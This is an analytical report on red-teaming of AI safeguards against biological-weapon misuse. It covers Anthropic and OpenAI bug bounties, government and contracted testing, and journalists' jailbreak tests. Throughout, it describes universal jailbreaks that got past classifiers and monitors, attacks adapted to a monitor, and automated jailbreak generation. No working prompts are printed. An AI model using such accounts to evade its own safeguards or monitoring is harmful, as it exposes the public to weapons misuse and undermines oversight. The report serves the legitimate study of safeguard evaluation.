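In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published more detailed results comparing four generations of classifiers. For each, testers had to get answers to eight CBRN questions. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it drew answers to at least six of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it drew answers to all eight.

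| Classifiers | Model they guarded | Testers' requests | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two such classifiers, the cheaper one screening first | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
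| A check on the model's internal signals, then a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The first row gives a reason not to rely on the February challenge. The four universal jailbreaks took 27 hours on average, less than the fastest winner needed in the challenge. The comparison is rough because the questions were different and the testers reported their own hours, but it is consistent with Anthropic's warning that a system built for real customers might be easier to beat.

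Cunningham and colleagues do not say which system Anthropic released with Opus 4. The safeguards report describes separate guards on inputs and outputs, which sounds more like the system in the first row than the one in the second. If so, the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which include four universal jailbreaks, may be the best available guide to how Opus 4's safeguards performed at launch.

The later systems look stronger, but the jailbreak counts are small. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak for every 53,000 requests against the first system and one for every 113,000 against the second. If the two systems were equally easy to beat, the second would still do at least this well about one time in four. Together, the three later systems had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 requests. If they were no better than the first, chance would produce a result this good less than one time in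 twenty. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions before it tested the last two systems, so better classifiers may not explain the whole improvement.

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts working outside the bounty did. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic later made the programme permanent. By March 2026, it was offering up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Accepted testers could attack its most advanced model and current classifiers for free, but they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from describing any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic had fixed it.

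### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI announced its first biological bounty on 17 July 2025, the day it launched ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that used a single prompt in a new chat to get the agent to answer ten biology and chemistry safety questions. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

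OpenAI invited testers it already trusted and accepted applications from people with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Everyone accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set nearly the same terms, and later rounds changed them only slightly:

| Model | Task for the top prize | Top prize | Start |
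|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 | Testing from 29 July 2025, 12 days after release |
| GPT-5 | Ten questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | Testing from 16 September 2025, 40 days after release |
| GPT-5.5 | Five questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | Applications from 23 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6, in a continuing programme | A universal jailbreak for OpenAI's set questions | $50,000 | Announced 9 July 2026 |

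The moderation condition made the GPT-5 task harder and more realistic. OpenAI relied heavily on detecting and banning dangerous users, so a jailbreak that set off its monitors might not work for long. But the rule that one prompt had to answer every question excluded people who could get the same information over a longer conversation or by adapting their approach to each question. Someone with months to work would not have to follow that rule. The $10,000 prize partly made up for this in 2025, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) listed no equivalent prize.

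Both 2025 bounties began after release, so they could help OpenAI find and fix weaknesses that users might already be exploiting, but they could not have influenced its decision to launch either product.

OpenAI's announcements of the later rounds do not mention whether anyone won the earlier ones. OpenAI (2026) also gave no results when it made the programme permanent and doubled the prize. It may have raised the prize because nobody had won and it wanted to attract better testers, or because somebody had won and it wanted more reports like theirs. The non-disclosure agreement barred any winners from revealing that they had won.

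The safeguards may have had weaknesses even though no results from the two bounties were published. OpenAI said that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and the release of GPT-5. The bounty testers may have found more, fewer or none, so the bounties provide very little public evidence about the safeguards, though they may have been useful to OpenAI.

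OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its general safety bounty and directs people to its private campaigns instead. Someone who found a biological jailbreak by accident would have to apply for one of these campaigns and sign the agreement to have a chance of being paid.

### Are a jailbroken model's answers still useful?

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still produce poor information, because the instructions that evade the classifiers can also make it harder for the model to work out a good answer. In the February challenge, Anthropic compared the average score of jailbreak answers that passed with that of a helpful-only model. The scores count how many of the expected details an answer contained.

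| Question | Pass mark | Jailbreak answers that passed | Helpful-only model | Share of the helpful-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 69% |

On seven of the eight questions, the jailbreak answers scored between 59 and 75 per cent of the helpful-only model's scores. Anthropic described the helpful-only scores as "consistently much higher", but the jailbreak answers scored slightly higher on the second question.

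These scores do not measure how much ability the model lost when jailbroken, as Anthropic partly acknowledged. Testers moved on as soon as they passed, so most of the averages are just above the pass mark, and the average on the last question is exactly the pass mark. Some testers might have got much more detail if they had been given a reason to continue. Anthropic later encouraged this by paying 5 per cent more for each answer that had at least three-quarters of an unguarded model's detail.

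The number of details is also a poor guide to how useful an answer is. An answer with 70 per cent of the expected details may leave a beginner stuck if it omits an essential step, though an expert might be able to fill the gap. A different 70 per cent might include everything that matters. The scoring also gives no credit for correct information that the helpful-only model did not mention.

Testing a jailbreak on harmless questions with known answers avoids some of these problems. The model has no reason to refuse, so any drop in its score should come from the jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Opus 4 this way, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of the questions correctly without a jailbreak, 49 per cent with one jailbreak and 32.3 per cent with the other.

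GPQA offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. One jailbreak therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about 85 per cent. This is a large loss, especially for a novice who cannot tell which answers are wrong. But the gap between the two jailbreaks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests attackers could find new ones that reduce the model's accuracy less.

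Two earlier papers from outside Anthropic, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) and *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found that jailbreaks can make models less capable. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that their own results were consistent with these findings. This agreement makes it less likely that the loss is specific to Anthropic's models or tests. It doesn't show how much ability Opus 4 would retain under the best jailbreak, which is what matters most to an attacker.

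### The trial with 24 novices

Anthropic's trial with 24 novices came closest to measuring whether a jailbreak would help a real attacker. The group with an expert's jailbreak planned no better than the group with only the internet, and worse than the group with a helpful-only model. Anthropic had checked that the tool applying the jailbreak worked and could get the model to answer virology questions, so the poor result was not due to the jailbreak failing altogether.

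But the trial tested only one jailbreak, and its groups were so small that it could reliably detect only very large differences. For two groups of n people, the smallest difference that a study will detect four times out of five is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / n)

The answer is in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary within a group. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the four-in-five chance of detection. They add up to 2.8, so with eight people in each group, the result is 2.8 × 0.5, or 1.4 standard deviations. A more exact calculation for groups this small gives about 1.5.

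That would be a very large effect. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with the jailbreak would have to do better than about 92 per cent of the people with only the internet. If the jailbreak improved scores by half a standard deviation, which could still matter in practice, the trial would have had only about a one in six chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore poor evidence that the jailbreak gave no help.

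The trial is better evidence that the jailbreak made the model less useful, because the difference between the jailbreak group and the helpful-only group was large enough to show up even with so few people. If the jailbreak group's extra day helped it, the jailbreak was even less useful than the scores suggest, but if the group lost more than a day's work to technical problems, the trial may have made the jailbreak look worse than it was.

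Anthropic called the results preliminary and published them without the participants' individual scores. The results agree well with those of the GPQA test, and together they suggest that many jailbreaks would be a poor substitute for a model without safeguards. Neither is much evidence about a jailbreak that someone has spent months improving.

### What about a finder who does not report?

A bounty can prove that a jailbreak exists and give the company a chance to fix the weakness before more people find it. It can also give a rough idea of how much effort participants need under the bounty's rules. But participants are willing to apply, follow those rules and report what they find, and a malicious attacker may do none of this.

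Someone with a dangerous aim would lose the use of a jailbreak by reporting it, so Anthropic was counting on other people to find and report the same weakness soon enough.

Anthropic acknowledged that its bounty would be less effective if universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere. A larger reward might persuade someone who mainly wants money to report a jailbreak instead of selling it, but it would do little to persuade someone who wants to use the jailbreak.

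The time needed would not necessarily stop such a person either. The universal jailbreak against a system guarding Opus 4 took 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of full-time work. That is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but not for a skilled attacker who expects a project to take months. Most novices would lack the skill to find one. Even a skilled attacker would have to work without the testers' sample questions, scoring guides and authorised access, and would risk losing an account.

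How much this matters depends on how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. If different testers keep finding the same jailbreaks, there may be few others. Suppose two groups work separately and each finds ten jailbreaks, five of which are the same. A simple estimate of the total is 10 × 10 / 5, or 20, of which the groups have found 15. If they had only one in common, the estimate would be 100.

Anthropic later reported that many known jailbreaks used overlapping weaknesses, which is encouraging for this reason. But its non-disclosure agreement keeps the jailbreaks secret even after they are fixed, so outsiders cannot make this estimate. Secrecy also has a clear benefit, since a published jailbreak might help someone find a new version of it.

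Bounties could also have shown how likely Anthropic was to catch someone who found a jailbreak but didn't report it. Anthropic knew which accounts belonged to testers and which jailbreaks they had reported, so it could check how many of those jailbreaks its offline monitoring had detected without the reports. Anthropic planned to do this, but it later scaled back the monitoring.

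## What did government and contracted testers find?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's safeguards before ChatGPT agent launched, and one against GPT-5 that got past every layer. Contracted testers usually got past some layers but not all. Anthropic disclosed that British and American government testers had also found universal jailbreaks against its classifiers, but published far less detail than OpenAI. Both companies fixed many of these flaws, though OpenAI had not finished its fixes when it released GPT-5.

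### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI recruited 16 people who had doctorates relevant to biosafety and had already red-teamed its reasoning models. They used a pre-release version of the agent with early versions of the monitors. Each tester chose a rubric that listed dangerous content based on OpenAI's threat model, and tried to make the agent produce as much of that content as possible.

The testers submitted 110 cases that they thought were unsafe. They also submitted 69 that they thought were safe but worth checking, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious. Of these 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either made a fix before launch or decided that its policy allowed the content. It did not publish how many cases fell into each group, so the 16 could all be serious failures, or they could only show that the rubric was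 stricter than the policy. OpenAI also did not publish how many hours the testers spent.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking the agent. It found three flaws, each of which let an attacker past some layers of safeguards but not all. FAR.AI concluded that the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, so they might all fail if someone defeated that monitoring.

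OpenAI also tested whether novices could get useful help from ChatGPT agent. It first tried the method on experienced red-teamers without a biosafety background, then used a vendor's contractors, who had studied science or engineering subjects other than biology. Everyone spent at least a day learning to use ChatGPT agent, then took two one-hour quizzes about producing known biological agents. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for only one.

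| | Average without ChatGPT agent | Average with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| First quiz | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Second quiz | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect (0.6 standard deviations) and did not find one. The published averages and margins imply a gain of roughly 0.26 standard deviations on the first quiz and none on the second. That gain could easily be due to chance, but the true gain could also be twice as large. OpenAI cited these quizzes as evidence that users could not gradually collect dangerous information over many sessions. An hour-long quiz is weak evidence for that, especially since OpenAI expected attackers to need weeks or months. OpenAI made the same argument for GPT-5, apparently relying on the same quizzes.

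AISI had the most success breaking the safeguards. It first attacked an earlier version of them on o3. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven before launch and said it would give AISI the updated system for further testing.

### GPT-5

OpenAI's biological testing of GPT-5 included three campaigns by its own recruited experts, and work by FAR.AI, AISI and a company called Gray Swan, which runs an online arena where people compete to jailbreak models. The results look very different depending on whether a tester had to beat only GPT-5's training or the monitors as well:

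| Testers | Effort | Got past the model's training | Got past every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 people with biology doctorates | About 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 with practically useful information | None, in OpenAI's judgement |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours | Several partial flaws | One possible attack, with much worse answers |
| Gray Swan participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports | None of the 60 examples that OpenAI checked |
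| AISI | Not published | Several jailbreaks, with no loss of ability | One |

The 19 experts attacked GPT-5 through the API for ten days, using a shared chat channel to build on one another's findings. According to OpenAI, they produced a report about every eight hours. Most reports contained some forbidden biological content, but only three, or one for every 127 hours of work, had specific, actionable information that OpenAI thought would be useful for developing a weapon. OpenAI concluded that its monitor would have blocked all three. A prototype of the monitoring system was running during the campaign, so OpenAI presumably meant a later version.

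About 1 per cent of the Gray Swan participants' attempts succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the successes by method into six groups. It checked ten examples from each group against the monitor, which would have blocked 58 of the 60. OpenAI judged the other two to be harmless answers that it had mistakenly counted as successes. The 58 examples came from only six methods, and a monitor that blocks one example of a method will probably block the other nine. The result is therefore weaker evidence than 58 independent examples would provide. A monitor that missed 5 per cent of harmful answers would block all 58 independent examples only about one time in twenty.

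Running finished attacks through the monitor has a more general problem. Most of these attackers were trying to get an answer out of GPT-5, and an attacker who learned that the monitor had blocked an attack would change it and try again. The test shows that the monitor stopped attacks that people had not adapted to it.

AISI adapted its attacks to the monitor. Its jailbreaks got past GPT-5's own refusals without making the model less capable, but the monitor flagged the answers from most of them. One jailbreak also got past the monitor, and OpenAI wrote on the day of release that it "is being patched". According to OpenAI, anyone developing this jailbreak on the public service would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account.

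FAR.AI found no attack that both got past every layer of safeguards and produced good answers. OpenAI had begun to fix some of the weaknesses FAR.AI reported and planned to strengthen the system after release. It wrote that its section on remaining risks covered any flaws it had not addressed, but that section discusses only broad subjects, such as disagreements about policy and the difficulty of identifying an app's users, so an outsider cannot tell from it which of the reported weaknesses were still unfixed.

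The other two expert campaigns compared GPT-5 with o3. Testers judged GPT-5 safer in 60 per cent of direct comparisons, plus or minus about 7 points. When testers tried to score as highly as possible on ten weapons rubrics, the two models performed similarly, though o3 often revealed slightly more. This modest improvement in the model itself fits the other evidence that GPT-5's protection depended mainly on the monitors.

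OpenAI's figures for total effort are harder to interpret because two of its documents describe them differently. The GPT-5 system card counts more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside people across all red-teaming of the model, including work on violent attacks and on hidden instructions in web pages. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), which OpenAI published a month later, attributes "5000+ hours" to testing its biological safeguards. The card gives hours for only two biological exercises, which total about 460.

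### AISI's unusual access

OpenAI gave AISI access that ordinary users don't have, including prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, and the internal guidance that defined biological misuse. AISI could read the reasoning of the monitor models, which showed why they had blocked an answer or let it through. OpenAI also switched off account bans during testing, turned off individual safeguards so that AISI could attack the others separately, and built special configurations based on earlier results. The two teams met about once a week.

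In response to AISI's dozen or so detailed reports, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policy, and retrained parts of its classifiers. It also tested its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they revealed configuration mistakes that let harmful content bypass the monitors. Testing the monitors separately would have missed these mistakes.

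This access makes AISI's successes less informative about how long an ordinary attacker would need. AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning to see why an attempt failed, and they could keep trying without being banned. OpenAI said that some of the flaws AISI found would have been much harder for a malicious user to find.

But the access matters less to whether an attacker could use an existing flaw, since even a novice may be able to copy a finished jailbreak. Ordinary attackers also have some advantages over AISI, because there are many more of them and they can keep working long after a test ends. Some could find by luck a flaw that AISI found by studying the design.

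The argument about bans is sound but incomplete. Towards the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak against the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. Those alarms would stop a real attacker only if OpenAI connected them to one person, even across several accounts.

FAR.AI's results for GPT-5 don't show how much the access mattered. AISI found a full jailbreak with no reported loss of quality and FAR.AI did not, but AISI had also been working on the safeguards since May, while FAR.AI had a week.

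### What CAISI tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's counterpart to AISI. OpenAI gave it early access to prototypes of ChatGPT agent so it could test the biological safeguards with questions that OpenAI supplied. CAISI also evaluated GPT-5's safeguards and its biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. OpenAI published no biological findings from either round of testing.

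The findings that OpenAI did publish concerned the security of ChatGPT agent's users, not whether the agent would help someone make a weapon. After the July launch, CAISI found two serious flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

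In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said that CAISI had worked with the companies to identify security issues. NIST directed readers to the companies' posts and did not report any biological findings.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it wrote that AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) had jointly tested the model before launch, but it did not give the results. The tests covered potentially catastrophic risks from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the model's ability to act on its own.

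Four months later, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI and AISI had tested several versions of its classifiers on models including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Their access was similar to AISI's at OpenAI. They received early safeguards, models with different amounts of protection, design documents and lists of known weaknesses, and could see the classifiers' scores as they tested. At critical times they were in touch with Anthropic daily.

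The government testers found weaknesses before and after release, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some and improved its detection and filtering in response to others. One universal jailbreak exposed such a basic problem that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of repairing that one flaw. The redesign may have been the move to a single classifier that Cunningham and colleagues later tested, but Anthropic did not identify it.

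The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In September, Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards.

Anthropic did not publish how many flaws the testers found, how long they took, which body found which flaw, or which models were affected. CAISI may have contributed to findings about Anthropic's biological safeguards, but nobody can attribute a particular finding to it. Readers also cannot tell how many of the universal jailbreaks worked on Opus 4 at launch.

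### From ten minutes to seven hours

The AI Security Institute (AISI) later published its own comparison of two leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would make the models answer requests related to biological misuse.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
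| What it took | A publicly known weakness | A new and complex jailbreak |
| Harmful requests answered | 98% | 89% |

The time experts needed to develop a jailbreak rose about fortyfold between the two models, to seven hours. AISI credited the increase to extra layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's classifiers, and expected that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar jailbreak. It did not name the models, so the later one may not be one of the three discussed here, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

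Seven hours is still only one working day, much less than the 27 and 100 hours that successful participants needed in two of Anthropic's bounties. The systems may have differed, and AISI did not specify what access its experts had in this test, but the bounty figures may overstate how hard it is for professionals to find universal jailbreaks.

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It reported that these jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. This is a worse result for the companies than that of Anthropic's own tests, in which jailbreaks often made the model much less accurate. The percentages in the table, however, measure only how often the model answered. As AISI warned, they don't show whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could use them.

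The improvement also depended heavily on the company and the subject. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 30 minutes on one company's recent model and five hours on another's. On a single model, a jailbreak for another kind of harmful request took ten minutes, while one for biology took five hours. The AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and thought the differences came mainly from how much work companies had put into their defences.

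Hours of expert time may also become a less useful measure, because the AI Security Institute has since introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Did the repairs work?

These results can be read as a success, because skilled testers found flaws before most people could use the products, the companies made repairs, and OpenAI reported that AISI considered its full system substantially stronger as a result. A less comfortable reading is that skilled testers always get through, so each repair lasts only until somebody tries again.

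Both readings fit the evidence. The first is more convincing for novices working alone, since almost anyone can use a publicly known trick that takes ten minutes, unlike a new jailbreak that takes an expert a day. The second is more convincing for skilled attackers, or for a novice who gets a jailbreak from one. The second reading also weakens OpenAI's claim that users "cannot" cause severe harm with its safeguards in place. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it knew of a jailbreak that beat every layer of those safeguards. Until it fixed that flaw, its case depended on nobody else finding the jailbreak, or on catching anyone who did before they could do much with it.

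It is less clear whether the fixes worked. AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards repeatedly as OpenAI improved them, so it must have tested some of the earlier fixes. But OpenAI did not publish a retest of the seven patches for ChatGPT agent, or of the patch for the jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. It also reported no retest by FAR.AI. Anthropic gave both government bodies newer versions of its classifiers, but did not publish whether the old jailbreaks still worked against those versions.

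The companies also chose most of the findings the public saw about their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted their accounts on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute (AISI) had received in-depth access and referred readers to those accounts for the details. In December, AISI published its own measurements comparing models, but did not name the models.

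This testing was voluntary. Anthropic later kept one of its newest models out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Methods also differ between countries. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both objected to the lack of common standards between AISI and CAISI, and that some critics thought such tests could not establish whether a model was safe.

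## What did independent testers and journalists find?

Outsiders announced several quick jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 in 2025, but most did not defeat the new biological safeguards. Some got information on subjects the safeguards did not cover, and others worked only on other OpenAI models. The main exception was by FAR.AI, which apparently got past Anthropic's biological classifiers some time after its better-known jailbreak involving a chemical weapon.

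Getting a model to produce content its safeguard was designed to block is different from getting content the safeguard doesn't cover. Suppose the bakery's guard screens only for bread recipes. A customer who gets a bread recipe out of the chatbot has broken the guard, but one who gets a cake recipe has not. Although the bakery loses a recipe either way, only the loss of the bread recipe is evidence of how well the guard works.

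### FAR.AI's six-hour test of Claude Opus 4

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Ian McKenzie, a research engineer at FAR.AI, got the model to write detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. FAR.AI announced this in its newsletter, *FAR.AI 2025 Q2* (2025), and said McKenzie had drawn on its research into attacking several layers of safeguards at once. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude 4 You* that the test took six hours, and quoted a thread about it by Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive.

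FAR.AI seems to have run the test on its own initiative, since it mentioned no commission from Anthropic, only later discussions about fixing the weaknesses. But according to AI Frontiers' short profile *Adam Gleave*, FAR.AI tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, an Anthropic competitor. It also raises money for red-teaming, so it benefits when its findings attract attention.

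FAR.AI called the instructions detailed, but its newsletter item did not name anyone who had checked whether they would work. Gleave called the answers "helpful" but, in the passages thezvi quoted, did not explain how the team had decided that.

Anthropic does not seem to have published a formal reply, but someone who apparently worked there commented on a copy of thezvi's post *Claude 4 You*. The commenter, who referred to "our strongest ASL-3 protections", pointed out that they applied only to biological weapons at the time. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic had added that limit after the jailbreaks appeared, but found it in the earliest available archived copies of the announcement.

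Someone who seems to have been on the FAR.AI team later apologised for the confusion and said the team had missed a footnote about the limit. The mistake was easy to make because Anthropic had introduced the new measures as protection against CBRN weapons in general.

McKenzie had therefore worked outside the scope of the biological barrier rather than breaking it. Gleave's thread fits this explanation. He wrote that the team at first thought Opus 4 had no output filter, because none of its early answers triggered one. One would expect this from a classifier trained to detect a different kind of weapon. But the team later triggered the output filter occasionally, and it also had to get past the input filter, so the classifiers must have reacted to some chemistry.

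The result is still evidence of a weakness in Opus 4's protection against chemical misuse, which depended mainly on refusal training. A skilled engineer bypassed that training in less than a day.

The apology also made the more serious claim that the team had since found a flaw that did let it past the biology filters, using a general method that took about 40 person-hours to develop. FAR.AI reported the flaw and Anthropic patched it. FAR.AI's newsletters are consistent with this account. *FAR.AI 2025 Q2* says that FAR.AI refined McKenzie's method to work in other domains, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) says that the organization found "critical vulnerabilities" in Opus 4's safeguards and worked with Anthropic to reduce the risk.

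If the account is right, the jailbreak breached the ASL-3 barrier. The effort it took falls between the 27 and 100 hours that successful testers needed in two of Anthropic's bounties, so those figures may be a fair guide to how long a skilled outside team needs. But FAR.AI published no scores for the answers, so nobody else can tell how much the jailbreak reduced their quality.

FAR.AI also described the GPT-5 tests it had carried out with OpenAI before release. It found the safeguards stronger than those on earlier models such as o3, but wrote that it had "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI had dealt with the flaw before launch. OpenAI's account sounds less serious. It said that FAR.AI found one possible attack on the whole system, and that the answers obtained this way were much worse. Both accounts could be accurate, because an attack can get past every filter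 and still make the answers worse. FAR.AI's summary did not mention the quality of the answers.

### Other users' tests of Claude Opus 4

Like FAR.AI, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny got past some of Opus 4's safeguards on release day. According to the apparent Anthropic employee, Pliny's attack also concerned chemistry, so it had the same limitation as McKenzie's.

Another independent tester tried a single jailbreak on several companies' models, using six harmful requests. The requests covered explosives, anthrax, uranium enrichment, fraud against elderly people, a cyberattack on a public utility, and planning a terrorist attack. The tester made each request ten times per model, and a language model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful).

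When jailbroken, the Claude 4 models gave some of the most harmful answers, apart from Sonnet 4 with extended thinking. The Claude models produced almost nothing harmful when asked for the same things without the jailbreak. Opus 4 gave no answer when asked about anthrax, so the tester left that request out of its results. The tester thought Anthropic's classifiers had probably blocked it.

This observation is useful because all six requests used the same jailbreak on the same model. The jailbreak beat Opus 4's refusal training on other subjects, but the model returned nothing on the one request about a biological weapon, which is how the classifiers were supposed to work. The result also supports the idea that attacks on other subjects are weak evidence of how well the biological barrier holds.

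However, the test covered only one question and one jailbreak. Even a classifier that let through a quarter of such requests would block ten in a row about one time in eighteen. Ten attempts with the same wording are also far from independent. Anthrax is an obvious biological weapon, so the request would have been easy to recognise, and the tester did not report trying to adapt the jailbreak to the classifiers. The result suggests the classifiers stopped a casual attempt, but it doesn't show whether they would stop a persistent attacker.

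The scores for the other subjects also need some caution. The tester thought the language model had probably rated some answers too harshly, especially those from Opus 4, and that its ratings did not reflect how much harmful material an answer contained.

### Security firms and GPT-5

At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. The security firm NeuralTrust reported getting instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages, and another firm, Tenable, reported getting similar instructions after four.

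A third firm, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 percentage scores, where higher is better:

| | No safety instructions added | Basic safety instructions added |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Safety | 13.6% | 57.1% |
| Business alignment | 1.7% | 43% |

None of the results that SC Media reported concerned biology, and a conversation about a Molotov cocktail falls outside the scope of OpenAI's biological monitors. The two jailbreaks therefore tested GPT-5's general training rather than its biological safeguards. They also produced information that is much easier to find, and much less dangerous, than instructions for a biological weapon.

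The claims are still somewhat relevant to biology, because GPT-5's training is also its first layer of protection against biological misuse. If that training can fail within three or four messages on one subject, OpenAI has good reason not to rely on it for another. The company already used monitors for biology in addition to training.

The SPLX scores are harder to use. They combine many kinds of attack, and one of the measures, "business alignment", has little to do with weapons. The scores also changed a lot when SPLX added basic instructions, so they depend heavily on how a customer sets up the model.

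All three firms sell security products or services, so they have a commercial reason to find flaws in a famous new product and announce them quickly. This helps explain why they chose subjects that gave quick results. Their claims may still be true, and jailbreaks that need so few messages should be easy for others to check. In comments published by SC Media, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "continually improving safeguards" against jailbreaks and did not dispute any particular claim.

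### The NBC News tests

NBC News ran a more informative test, because it tried the same jailbreak on several OpenAI models. It published the results in October 2025 in *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions*. The jailbreak was a short prompt that any user could send, and it produced hundreds of answers about explosives, chemical agents, biological weapons and nuclear bombs.

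| Model | How people could use it | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 attempts |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, after reaching a usage limit | 49% |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older option | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free to download | 243 of 250 attempts (97.2%) |

GPT-5 did far better than the other models, as the jailbreak failed in all 20 attempts. If the jailbreak had worked as often on GPT-5 as on GPT-5-mini, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 700,000. But 20 attempts are too few to show that GPT-5 was immune, because a jailbreak that works 10% of the time would still have about a 1 in 8 chance of failing 20 times in a row.

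The results also do not show which safeguard protected GPT-5. NBC News reported that the model declined to answer, but its training alone could explain that. Many of the questions across the tests were not about biology, so the biological monitors may have had little effect.

The two models at the bottom of the table are open-weight, so anyone can run them without OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI used a different kind of protection for them. It wrote in *gpt-oss* that it had filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data. A model that has learned less may give a less useful answer even when it agrees to help.

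NBC News described one expert review, in which Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Individual steps often appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together as complete instructions. The success rates in the table therefore measure how often the models gave instructions, not how often those instructions would work. NBC News did not mention a similar review of answers from GPT-5-mini or o4-mini.

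NBC News also tried its jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all of them refused. This is encouraging, but it was a test of only one jailbreak, and a different one might have worked better on those models and worse on OpenAI's.

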